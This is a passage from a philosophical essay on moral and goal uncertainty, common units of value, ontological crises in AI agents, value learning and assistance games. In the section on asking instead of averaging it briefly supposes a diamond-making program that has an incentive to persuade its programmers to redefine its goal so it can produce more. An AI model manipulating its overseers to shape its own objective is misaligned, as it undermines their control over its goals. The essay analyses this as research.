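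MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. A prioritarian could value benefits to the well-off as much as a utilitarian does and benefits to the badly off more, or she could value benefits to the badly off the same and benefits to the well-off less. There seems to be no principled way to decide which description is right.

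Even when two theories value the same thing, there can be two units for comparing them that lead to opposite choices. MacAskill and colleagues quote a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the original average is 1, total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, while the average falls by 0.5. If one unit of total happiness is worth the same as one unit of average happiness, the gain is 12 billion times the loss. Hedden thinks it is crazy that an agent would then have to support the policy unless she was more than 99.99999999% confident that only the average matters.

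Both theories favor making one person happier when the population stays the same. In a population of 6 billion, an extra unit of happiness for one person raises the total by 1 and the average by one six-billionth. If these two increases are equally good, the policy's loss of 0.5 in the average is equivalent to losing 3 billion units of total happiness. The policy adds 6 billion units to the total, so at even odds she should support it. But she could make the same comparison in a population of 24 billion, where the loss is equivalent to 12 billion units, and then she should oppose the policy.

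The reasons behind a theory may sometimes help us compare its values with another theory's. In his thesis, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) proposes basing comparisons on the content of theories, including their explanations for the values they assign. If somebody holds the brain-size account because she thinks that small brains produce only faint pains, she lowers the value of the chicken's pain and leaves the human's unchanged, which supports *k* = 1. If she instead thinks that every neuron matters equally, her theory measures pain in neurons while the equality account measures it in animals, so her reasons don't provide an exchange rate.

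Ordinary speech also suggests that some comparisons make sense. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could reply that stealing has merely moved down her ranking of acts. But it seems possible for someone to come to care more about everything at once, which a ranking could not express. On balance, Hudson's objection shows only that a common unit is sometimes unavailable. The case for a common unit is strongest when one view keeps everything the other values and adds something to it.

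### Choosing without a common unit

An agent can sometimes choose without a common unit. If one act has at least as high an expected utility as another under every model, and a higher one under at least one model, it has a higher value for any positive αᵢ. Philosophers call this dominance. In the choice between one human and some number of chickens, dominance gives an answer when there is 1 chicken or there are 100 or more. The scale matters only for numbers in between, as the table shows for even odds.

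| Chickens he could spare instead of one human | Values of *k* at which he should spare the chickens |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Above 0.98 |
| 10 | Above 0.1 |
| 50 | Above about 0.0102 |
| 99 | Above about 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | All |

The table also shows that he may not need an exact scale. If he is confident that *k* is between 0.01 and 1, he should spare 60 chickens rather than one human, even though the brain-size account implies the opposite.

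The diamond-making program that values every universe without basic carbon atoms equally would need a new utility function to choose between acts in those universes. The difference *u*ᵢ(*a*) − *u*ᵢ(*b*) is zero there for any two acts, and no choice of scale can change that.

A more radical policy is to act on the most probable theory and ignore the rest. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a version of this approach, which requires no comparison between theories. The man with the chickens cannot use it, because his two accounts are equally probable. Suppose he becomes 51% confident in the brain-size account and must choose between sparing one human and sparing 99 chickens. Under the policy, he would spare the human. On the brain-size account this is better by only 1/100 of a human's pain, and on the equality account it is worse by the equivalent of 98 human pains. If he weighed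 both accounts by their probability, he would spare the human only if *k* were below about 1/9,400.

The policy also depends on how the agent counts theories. If he is 40% confident in the brain-size account and 60% confident in equality, he should follow the equality account. But if equality has two versions that disagree only about fish, each with a probability of 30%, the brain-size account becomes the most probable theory. He should then spare a human rather than 99 chickens, even though that choice doesn't involve fish. Defenders can treat versions as one theory when they always recommend the same acts, but these two recommend different acts in some choices that involve fish.

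Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which one faction would give a chicken 2/3 of a human's weight, another would give it 1/10, and the two bargain over how to spend his charitable resources. Karnofsky similarly expected Open Philanthropy to divide its money into buckets and spend each according to a different view. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, since no single view gets everything. It helps less when there is only one choice to make and nothing to divide.

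Even splitting a budget between views may require comparisons between them. Karnofsky thought that one view should give up an ordinary amount of good when this would let another do an exceptional amount. In his example, improving a year of human life normally costs $500, but a rare opportunity would improve 2 million years for $1 million, which is 1,000 times better than the usual rate. On a single metric that values a chicken's year at 0.5% of a human's, the money would still do more than twice as much good in campaigns for chickens, but Karnofsky's principle favors the rare opportunity. To apply the principle, he has to compare how exceptional each opportunity is by the standards of its own view, which already involves a rough common scale.

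An agent doesn't need a common scale if its models agree about which act is better, or if it is willing to ignore all but one of them. If it wants to give weight to several conflicting models in a single choice, it seems to need at least a rough common scale, though Jennifer Carr argues that it can do without comparisons between whole theories.

### When there are no probabilities either

A common scale is not enough if the goal is indeterminate. Rest mass and relativistic mass are equal for a body at rest, so the mass-maximizing agent has an obvious common unit in the kilogram at rest, which can be worth 1 on both refinements. But like Alpha facing the Cabinet, the agent has no probabilities for the refinements.

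Williams proposes that in such cases an act is permissible if and only if at least one refinement ranks it best. He calls this rule Caprice, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson. The αᵢ don't affect which acts are permissible, because changing a refinement's unit doesn't change which act it ranks best. To stop agents from always favoring the same refinement, Williams adds that they should choose at random among the permissible acts, giving an act a higher chance the more refinements favor it. The agent uses these chances only to pick an act, not to average utilities.

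Suppose the mass-maximizing agent can produce three 1 kg bodies at rest, two 1 kg bodies moving at 0.8 times the speed of light, or one 2.9 kg body moving at 0.48 times the speed of light.

| Option | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies at rest | 3 kg | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| Two fast bodies | 2 kg | 3.33 kg | 2.67 kg |
| One slower body | 2.9 kg | 3.31 kg | 3.10 kg |

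If the agent's goal had a definite meaning that the agent didn't know, and it thought each reading equally likely, it should produce the single slower body. Under Caprice, this is the only option it must not choose, because each refinement ranks another option higher. Ordinary dominance would not rule it out, because neither of the other options is better on both refinements.

Williams accepts this consequence and illustrates it with a patient for whom it is indeterminate whether he is alive or dead. Doctors can give him an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or nothing. The excellent treatment is best if he is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead. If the doctors didn't know whether he was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible compromise. If it is indeterminate, Williams's rule forbids the cheap treatment because it is best in neither case.

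Many people would find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Adam Elga raised a related objection. A broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit of utility, to wait five minutes before deciding whether to invest. Alpha knows that if he waits, he will choose at random. If he is Omega, investing now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56. If he isn't, refusing now is worth −90 and waiting is worth −94. Under both refinements, he should therefore turn down the free money, even though he could wait and still do whatever he would have done now.

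Williams thinks Alpha should wait, and changes the theory to allow it. On the version he likes most, someone who acts on one refinement makes up her mind about the indeterminate question and is bound by her answer afterwards. Waiting is then the better choice on each refinement, because it is evaluated on the assumption that Alpha will follow that same refinement after the delay. Similarly, once the mass-maximizing agent had produced the fast bodies, it would keep treating mass as relativistic mass. An arbitrary choice would make its goal more definite, as we should perhaps expect if no fact settles what the goal means.

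Some people who believe in indeterminacy can still average. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* describes a bird that values blue things and can make either one blue object or two that are borderline cases of blue. Some philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the pair could be worth 1.2 blue objects, and the bird should make the pair. If it is not true that borderline objects are blue, they may be worth nothing. The same idea would let the diamond-making program count carbon-14 as diamond to some degree. If that degree were above 2/3, the factory that makes 60 kg of each kind would beat the one that makes 100 kg of ordinary diamond. The program would no longer need a probability, but somebody would have to specify that degree.

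The scale itself may also be indeterminate. Williams describes someone who must donate a bag of goods to either a homeless charity or an arts charity, and knows how much good each would do with it. There may be no fact about how much art is worth a night's shelter. He cites Ruth Chang's observation that adding a penny to one side does not resolve such a choice. If the person had probabilities for each exchange rate between art and shelter, and the two options were exactly tied, a penny should break the tie. Another of Williams's papers, *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choices between conflicting values are in general choices under indeterminacy. Chang disagrees and thinks such hard choices have another source.

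If Williams is right, *k* may have no exact value, even for someone with definite probabilities for the two accounts of the mind. Suppose every value from 0.01 to 1 is acceptable. For each value, the man can average over the brain-size and equality accounts in the usual way. He should spare 60 chickens rather than one human, because every acceptable value favors the chickens. With only ten chickens, values below 0.1 favor the human and values above it favor the chickens, so Caprice permits either choice.

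## Whether doubt about the goal can be treated as doubt about a fact

The man choosing between one human and ten chickens had a separate utility function for each account of the mind and no agreed exchange rate between them. Jennifer Carr argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) that people in his position don't need an exchange rate if they assign probabilities to how much value each option has. She means value according to "the utility function determined by whichever moral theory is in fact correct". Someone who doesn't know how many coins are in a jar can give each number a probability and work out the expected number. Those probabilities all concern one quantity, the actual number of coins, and Carr thinks people can treat value the same way. If this works, even real doubt about a goal fits into a single expected-utility sum.

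Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, suggests a more exact definition. The correct function is one that would always lead an agent to decide in line with the correct moral views if she maximized its expected value whenever she was unsure of the facts. Such a function still has no natural unit. Carr's method supplies one by fixing two outcomes that the agent knows to differ in value, much as the Celsius scale uses freezing and boiling water. Call the worse outcome o₀ and the better one o₁. If *U* is the correct function in any unit at all, the value of an outcome *o* on the fixed scale is

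V(*o*) = [*U*(*o*) − *U*(o₀)] / [*U*(o₁) − *U*(o₀)]

The two fixed points then have values 0 and 1, and changing the unit of *U* makes no difference. The expected value of an act *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σᵥ P(V(*a*) = *v*) × *v*

where *v* stands for each value that the act might have. Suppose the diamond-making program is 70% confident that carbon-14 counts towards its goal. It can build the factory that makes 100 kg of ordinary diamond or the one that makes 60 kg of ordinary diamond and 60 kg of carbon-14 diamond.

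Fixed points: no diamond = 0, and 1 kg of ordinary diamond = 1

First factory: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100

Second factory: 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 60 = 102

The program should build the second factory. Its doubt about what diamond is enters the sum in the same way as the walker's doubt about the rain.

### Machines that learn what to value

AI researchers had already used much the same idea for a practical reason, which is that nobody knows how to write down everything people want. Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), objected to building extremely intelligent agents that maximize a reward signal, because that goal doesn't match human goals. He proposed "value learners", which maximize a utility function that they don't know at the start. Their designers have to specify what counts as evidence about that function. In simplified notation, a value learner chooses the act with the highest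 value of

EU(*a*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) Σᵤ P(*u* | *h*) *u*(*h*)

Here *h* is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and *u* is a candidate utility function. The first probability is an ordinary prediction. The second is the probability that *u* is the true goal, given that history.

Nick Bostrom illustrated the idea with an agent whose goal is to realize whatever values somebody has described on paper in a sealed envelope. The agent can't read the paper, but it can look for evidence about what is on it. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares such an agent to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. He would probably act on his best guesses while trying to learn more about her.

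*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the number θ on which it depends. In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3 and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that will learn nothing more should act as though θ equaled its average. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and fifty of each are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

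The human also has a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But if that leads the robot to make 50 of each instead of 90 staples, its work is worth 50 to her instead of 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

Early assistance games had very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human is building a house, and the assistant has to infer the plan from the human's actions. A simulated human working alone finished about 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. Working together, the human and the assistant finished about 80%, and the human placed or broke only 158 blocks. The assistant also learned from corrections. After it had built some walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks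 and the assistant removed the rest.

More recent work still assumes that the goal is a fact about the human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows the objective and the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preferences to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also has a robot average over the utilities a human might have, given the choices it has seen her make, but it recommends incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well. An agent with incomplete preferences may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them, so probabilities over complete utility functions don't describe it well.

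### When the fixed points disappear

A change of world model can remove the outcomes that an agent used as fixed points. The woman in Abram Demski's example might have chosen happy ancestors and unhappy ancestors as hers, because few things seemed more certain to her than that the first was better. If there are no ghosts, neither outcome can occur, and she can't use the difference between them to measure anything in the new model.

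She could choose again, because saving her child from the river and letting him drown are both possible with or without ghosts, and she has no doubt which is better. An agent can also replace its fixed points gradually, as long as the old and new ones overlap. Scientists once defined the metre by a metal bar and now define it by the speed of light, and they chose the new definition to match the old. This reply is adequate for people, because their everyday experiences are much the same under any physics they are likely to accept. It doesn't help Wei Dai's robot, which can't find anything from its old model in the new one.

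Dewey's agents avoid the robot's crash because their utility functions apply to histories of actions and observations, which an agent has whatever the world consists of. But someone who wanted such an agent to make diamond would still have to work out, as with AIXI, how to relate the agent's observations to the diamond that causes them.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, suggests how a machine might do this for itself. Programmers train it on examples labeled with the amount of diamond in each. It could perhaps infer what the labels describe with the same methods it uses to infer a world model from its observations. When it found a better model, it would go back to the examples and infer again what the labels describe. Soares thinks this approach is promising but needs new ideas, especially about models that describe the world at several levels at once, as people do when they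 think of a ring as both jewelry and atoms.

If the method worked, the examples would be the fixed points. The machine would have really encountered them, so a new theory could redescribe them but couldn't rule them out. The method relies on samples, as the externalist does, and has the same limits. It also can't help with happy ghosts, because there are no samples of them.

### Where the common unit comes from

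Even when the fixed points survive, knowing that they differ in value isn't enough. Suppose the diamond-making program's fixed points are having no diamond and having the second factory's whole output. That output is better than no diamond whether or not carbon-14 counts, so the pair meets Carr's condition. The second factory then has a value of 1 on both hypotheses. The first factory's value is 100/120, or about 0.83, if carbon-14 counts, and 100/60, or about 1.67, if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 1.08, which is more than 1, so the program should build the first factory.

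The program's probabilities and hypotheses are the same as before, and only the fixed points have changed. Choosing between the two pairs requires knowing which difference in value is the same size on both hypotheses. A kilogram of ordinary diamond seems the better choice, because the doubt about carbon-14 doesn't affect it. But choosing it for that reason means comparing value across hypotheses, which Carr hoped to avoid.

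Changing the probabilities can have the same effect as changing the comparison. If the program had kept its original fixed points and lowered its confidence that carbon-14 counts from 70% to about 54%, it would have valued the two factories in the same proportion as it did after the fixed points changed. Someone who hasn't settled on a unit could therefore adjust her credences (degrees of confidence) to get the answer she wants, then present them as her honest opinion about the true function.

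The assistance games have a unit of value because their designers chose one. In the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1 whatever θ is. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Making 50 of each is worth 50, while making 90 of either kind is worth 45 on average, so the robot should make both. But if the designers had fixed the value of a staple at 1, a paperclip would be worth either 1/9 or 9, which averages about 4.6, and the robot would make 90 paperclips. If they had instead fixed the value of a paperclip at 1, it would make 90 staples. Similarly, in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, each correct step towards the house is worth 1 whichever house the human has in mind.

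A designer could look for a unit in the person's other preferences, such as how long she would work for a box of staples. This makes sense if an hour of her time matters equally to her whatever she thinks of office supplies. That is a plausible but additional assumption, and the games as they stand don't need it because the reward formula already fixes the unit.

Aboodi agrees with Carr that an agent can average safely once all her hypotheses share a unit, but he doubts that avoiding theories helps her find one. His character Extani wonders whether it is acceptable to eat fish, and can't decide between the moral philosophies of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. In a second version of the story, Extani doesn't think about theories. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of one function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. He has no reason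 to believe the two functions use the same unit, so he can't justifiably add them up.

Aboodi then defends Carr with a character called Inti, whose doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Inti first assumes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, and rates eating the fish at 1, avoiding it at −1, and a neutral act, such as leaning slightly to the left, at 0. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and rates the options again in the same unit. Eating the fish is now −6, but avoiding it is still −1, because she would be just as frustrated at missing a meal she craves. If she gives each assumption a probability of 0.5, avoiding the fish is worth −1 and eating it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, so she should avoid it.

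Inti's frustration counts the same in both functions, which gives them a common unit. Aboodi thinks Inti can be justified in keeping its value constant because she constructs both functions herself with one unit in mind. He adds that nothing would change if she called each function a moral theory, so Carr's method may need the same conditions that make ordinary comparisons between theories legitimate.

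Aboodi finds it hard to see how people could meet those conditions when their doubt comes from trusting different experts, as Extani's does. An agent in an ontological crisis is like Extani if it has inherited one utility function for atoms from its designers and found another for nuclei in a textbook. It is like Inti if it writes both functions itself and uses ordinary diamond as the unit in both. Carr's method is a good way to use a common unit, but the agent has to get that unit from somewhere else.

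### If there is no true goal

An agent can have a good unit and still have nothing for its probabilities to be about. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, raises this problem for moral uncertainty. Moral realism, as he uses the term, is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on who is speaking, including facts that would settle hard and contested questions. Gloor asks how someone who is morally uncertain, and so has only an unclear view of these facts, can be confident that they exist.

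One answer is that people can be sure something is there before they know what it is. A traveler who sees a large grey animal behind some bushes may not know whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but she knows it belongs to some species. Early chemists and mathematicians might seem to have been in the same position.

Gloor doubts that they were. He imagines a prehistoric person who counts mammoths and has a vague idea of "counting and things related to it". Negative numbers may seem a natural extension of this idea, but it is unclear whether it also covers fractions, imaginary numbers, geometry or set theory. Nothing the mammoth counter ever thought would settle this, so Gloor concludes that there is no correct answer. Mathematicians came to share methods for deciding what belongs to their subject, but moral philosophers have not, and even utilitarians who reason carefully disagree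 about what wellbeing is. Gloor thinks there may be nothing more precise to discover.

The argument isn't decisive against realists, since a fact can exist before anyone has a reliable method for finding it. But it shows that a realist needs some reason for confidence beyond her own sense of being unsure. Gloor thinks moral uncertainty is a workable idea, but he would replace it with three narrower ones. A person may be unsure whether moral realism is true, or unsure what she would value after reflecting under good conditions. Or her values may be under-defined, meaning that her beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values.

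The second of these allows Carr's method to be used even if there are no moral facts. The agent can replace the correct moral theory with the utility function she would reach by reflection, provided that reflection would lead to only one. Gloor thinks this holds only in part. People do discover things when they reflect, but he thinks they also have to form convictions, and that no moment is uniquely right for them to stop being open-minded and commit. If the agent would reach different conclusions on different occasions, she could still assign a probability to each, but it would be the probability that she would decide on that conclusion. If she used these probabilities to average the conclusions, she would be treating one of her possible future selves as right and the others as mistaken, even though none of them has made a mistake.

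*Value uncertainty* likewise treats the unknown as a fact about people, so that those who reject moral facts can still use methods for moral uncertainty. It compares inferring someone's present values to fitting a curve to data, because several sets of values may explain the same behavior. For example, someone who didn't know that Garry Kasparov was unable to beat the computer Deep Blue could explain his defeat by supposing that he wanted to lose. Better information about his abilities removes that kind of doubt. But the essay also denies that people have values neat and stable enough to build a utility function from. It aims for the closest equivalent, and two quite different functions might be equally close.

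A defender of the single sum could stop claiming that its weights are probabilities. For Dana, who values both welfare and rights, the essay suggests using methods designed for moral uncertainty but weighting each value by how important it feels to her. The arithmetic would be the same as Carr's, but the weights would mean something different, because Dana isn't trying to find out which value is true. If she gives welfare a weight of 0.7, no discovery could show that the right weight was 1 all along, so she has no reason to investigate whether it is.

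Bostrom's envelope helps show how much of a goal can be a matter of fact. The agent can assign ordinary probabilities to what is written on the paper inside, because there is a fact about that. Suppose the agent opens the envelope and reads, in the handwriting of a collector who died in 1700, "Get as much jade as you can." The agent now knows everything about the paper, but if Joseph LaPorte is right about the history of the word "jade", it still has no answer to whether jadeite counts.

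### Asking instead of averaging

In his Arbital article on ontology identification, Yudkowsky considers an agent that searches a new world model for the things its goal mentions and finds several matches. He thinks it would be better for the agent to ask its programmers which one they meant than to optimize a probabilistic mix of them, "as if it were uncertain of which match were the true one". Asking is especially important if the matches call for different strategies.

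An agent that merely lacked a fact wouldn't need this advice as a separate rule. Suppose again that the diamond-making program is 70% confident that carbon-14 counts. If it could learn the answer before building, it would build the second factory if carbon-14 counts and the first if it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114. Acting on the mix has an expected value of 102. So the program should ask if doing so would reduce its output by less than the equivalent of 12 kg of ordinary diamond, and otherwise build the second factory without asking. Assistance games likewise need no added rule about asking because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, they give an assistant an incentive to interact with the user to resolve its uncertainty.

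So if there is a true match, the program can already use the mix to decide when to ask the programmers, and it should also act on the mix when asking isn't worth it. Advising the program *not* to use the mix makes more sense if there are several matches and no fact makes one of them the true one. The program then faces ambiguity rather than ignorance, and the programmers would be choosing a match when they answer, rather than giving evidence about which one is true.

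The program might try to treat the ambiguity as ignorance of a fact about the future by assigning a probability to what the programmers will say. But if carbon-14 counts whenever they say it does, the program has a reason to persuade them to say yes, because it can then make 120 kg of diamond instead of 100 kg. It would have no such reason if their answer only reported a fact, because persuading them wouldn't change the fact. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* rules out this influence by fixing the human's preferences before play begins. That restriction is reasonable when the human has a preference, but a programmer who has never thought about isotopes can't meet it.

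Another defense of Yudkowsky's advice, which doesn't depend on ambiguity, is that the agent's probabilities may be badly wrong. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to recognize photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. It did very well until it was tested on new photographs, because the original photographs with tanks had all been taken on a cloudy day and the program had learned to recognize dark pictures. A machine that had learned its goal this way might give nearly all its probability to the wrong match and so assign little value to asking. A designer worried about this could require it to ask anyway.

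This is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to doubts about physics, which Yudkowsky treats differently from doubts about the goal. The same article lists, as a possible topic for later research, agents that optimize across a probability distribution over environments in which the objects of value differ. He seems content for an agent to average over ways the world might be, but he objects to its averaging over ways of reading its goal. To justify that objection, he needs some difference between the two beyond the risk of error.

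Asking also takes more skill than the advice suggests. Soares imagines a machine that spends its first week asking the programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking human shapes need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. It is obvious to people that the last question matters most, but the machine would already have to know a good deal about human values to see this. It also has to decide when to stop asking. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study when an agent should act on its present utility function and when it should pause to refine its values.

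The two kinds of doubt also differ in how much authority the programmer has. If she tells the program that the crystal in its tray is diamond, it should still trust a reliable chemical test that shows she is wrong. But no test can show she is wrong about whether carbon-14 diamond counts if that question had no answer until she gave one.

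## Whether choices and inquiry can show which kind of doubt an agent has

An agent's choices alone may not show whether it doubts the facts or its own goal. When the agent averages over several world models, its choices depend only on the product pᵢαᵢ for each model, where pᵢ is the model's probability and αᵢ is the scale of its utilities. A high probability with a small scale can therefore lead to the same choices as a low probability with a large scale.

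Suppose two sisters are unsure whether their ancestors' ghosts exist. The elder thinks ghosts are 80% likely, and her actions matter to her equally either way. The younger thinks ghosts are only 50% likely, but that everything she does matters four times as much if the ancestors are watching. Each can hold a ceremony, worth 10 if there are ghosts and nothing otherwise, or mend a cousin's roof, worth 6 in either case. (The younger sister multiplies both numbers by four if there are ghosts.)

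| | Elder sister | Younger sister |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × scale if there are ghosts | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Probability × scale if there are none | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Value of the ceremony | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Value of mending the roof | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6 | 2 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 15 |

Each of the younger sister's totals is 2.5 times the older sister's, and the same would be true of any other act. The sisters therefore always make the same choices, although one is fairly confident that there are ghosts and the other has no idea whether there are.

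The younger sister is less sure than the elder whether there are ghosts, but she is no keener to investigate. Suppose the sisters can leave food at the family grave overnight. They agree that it will be gone by morning with probability 0.9 if there are ghosts and 0.3 if there are only foxes. If the food is gone, both hold the ceremony. If it is still there, the elder sister's confidence in ghosts falls from 80% to 36% and the younger's from 50% to 12.5%, and both mend the roof. The experiment raises the elder sister's expected utility from 8 to 8.52 and the younger's from 20 to 21.3. Each gains 6.5%, so they would make the same sacrifices to carry it out.

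This works for any experiment. By Bayes' rule, evidence *e* multiplies the probability of each model by P(*e* | *i*), the probability of seeing *e* if model *i* is true. An agent that will see the result before it acts therefore has an expected utility of

Σₑ maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ αᵢ P(*e* | *i*) *u*ᵢ(*a*)

Here too, pᵢ and αᵢ appear only as a product. As long as the sisters agree about P(*e* | *i*), no experiment can tell them apart.

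An agent's inquiries show what it treats as evidence. If a program spends resources on a chemical test of its crystal, it presumably thinks the result bears on what it should do. If it has tested everything and still asks its programmers about carbon-14, it is probably unsure about its goal. An agent that never asks is harder to interpret. Dana isn't in doubt and gives welfare a weight of 0.7, but somebody who is 70% confident that only welfare matters, and who thinks no evidence could settle the question, could behave exactly as Dana does.

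### Savage's assumption

Economists and statisticians often infer people's probabilities from their choices. The usual justification is a theorem from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented by exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. For example, if she would rather receive $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry, she must think rain is more likely.

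The inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. Savage's theory assumes more generally that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. When it does, economists call the utility state-dependent. The economist Robert Aumann gave an example in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man loves his wife, who needs an operation and has an even chance of surviving it. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on her death, because he could hardly enjoy the money without her. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than to die.

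One remedy is to describe the prizes more fully, so that $100 for a husband and $100 for a widower count as different outcomes. But then the observer needs to know how the man would choose between these outcomes in each state, including the impossible one of $100 and a living wife in the state where she has died. Ontological crises raise the same difficulty. A diamond made of basic carbon atoms can't exist in a universe of quarks, so nobody can offer it to an agent there as a prize.

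Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem remains even when an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms. In their example, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs, and an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first, second or third state. If a dollar has the same value to her in every state, she thinks the states are equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, since each is worth a dollar. If a yen has the same value to her in every state, her probabilities are about 41%, 32% and 27%. Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only after someone has chosen which prize to treat as constant in value.

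In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler develop a version of Savage's theory for agents whose utilities depend on the state of the world. Many sets of probabilities then fit the same preferences, and the paper uses economic theory to justify selecting one. This may be a good way to decide what economists should mean by "subjective probability", but it is less helpful to a designer who wants to know what a machine believes.

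An agent that gives a model zero probability behaves exactly like one that values everything in it equally. Arbital makes this point about AIXI-atomic, an agent whose hypotheses include no quarks. The difference still matters to anyone repairing the agent. If its programmers added quark universes to its hypotheses but its utility function still gave them all the same value, AIXI-atomic would come to believe the right physics and behave exactly as before.

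### Asking the agent what it believes

The younger sister could simply say that she thinks ghosts are 50% likely. To encourage honest answers, statisticians use scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities. Under one common rule, someone who states a probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² points if the event happens and *q*² points if it doesn't. If her real probability is *p*, her expected loss is

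*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

But the rule can fail if the points buy things the younger sister cares about. Everything matters four times as much to her if there are ghosts, so she will minimize 0.5 × 4(1 − *q*)² + 0.5 × *q*² by answering 0.8, which is also her sister's answer. To get her real probability, the questioner would need a prize that is worth the same to her with or without ghosts, and would have to know her scale to choose one.

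A scored report therefore separates the sisters only if they care about accuracy for its own sake, or at least don't let the prize affect their answers. Most people can easily meet this condition. We can also check the sisters' records on other questions. If about half of the things the younger sister calls 50% likely turn out to be true, she is probably using the numbers as other people do.

Track records are less useful for distinguishing world models that predict the same observations. AIXI-atomic could use its theory of a giant simulating computer to predict its webcam's pictures as accurately as a physicist who believed in quarks, so scoring those predictions wouldn't show which universe it thinks it lives in. Its designers would have to examine its hypotheses directly, which they could do because they chose the form the hypotheses take.

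### When the facts are in

Another approach is to ask whether the agent would still have doubts if it knew which model was true and every fact about the world within that model. The program that wants more of the crystal in its tray would have none, while the program that wants diamond would still be unsure about carbon-14. This test seems to distinguish doubt about the facts from doubt about the goal better than any pattern of choices does.

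The test also shows that some doubts about scale are temporary. If the sisters learned for certain that there were no ghosts, it would no longer matter how much more their actions would count if ghosts existed. Only one scale would be left, and changing it would not alter any choice. The woman in Abram Demski's example, though, would still wonder whether honesty mattered.

However, a doubt that remains once an agent knows all the physical facts isn't necessarily about its goal. Those who think that a goal already contains an answer for each model can compare the program's doubt about carbon-14 to doubt about the result of a multiplication. On their view, ideal reflection on the program's standards would remove its doubt, just as calculation would remove doubt about the multiplication, so the program's doubt is about a fact, namely what its standards imply.

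Some philosophers hold that a fully rational person would never be uncertain about which theory of value is true. Podgorski calls this claim normative omniscience and argues against it in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. Finding the right moral theory plausibly requires roughly accurate moral intuitions, which a rational person may not have. Arguments for similar claims don't establish normative omniscience either. Michael Titelbaum, for example, defends the thesis that false beliefs about rationality are irrational, and admits that even this sounds incredible. But his thesis doesn't cover beliefs about morality, or people who are unsure without believing anything false.

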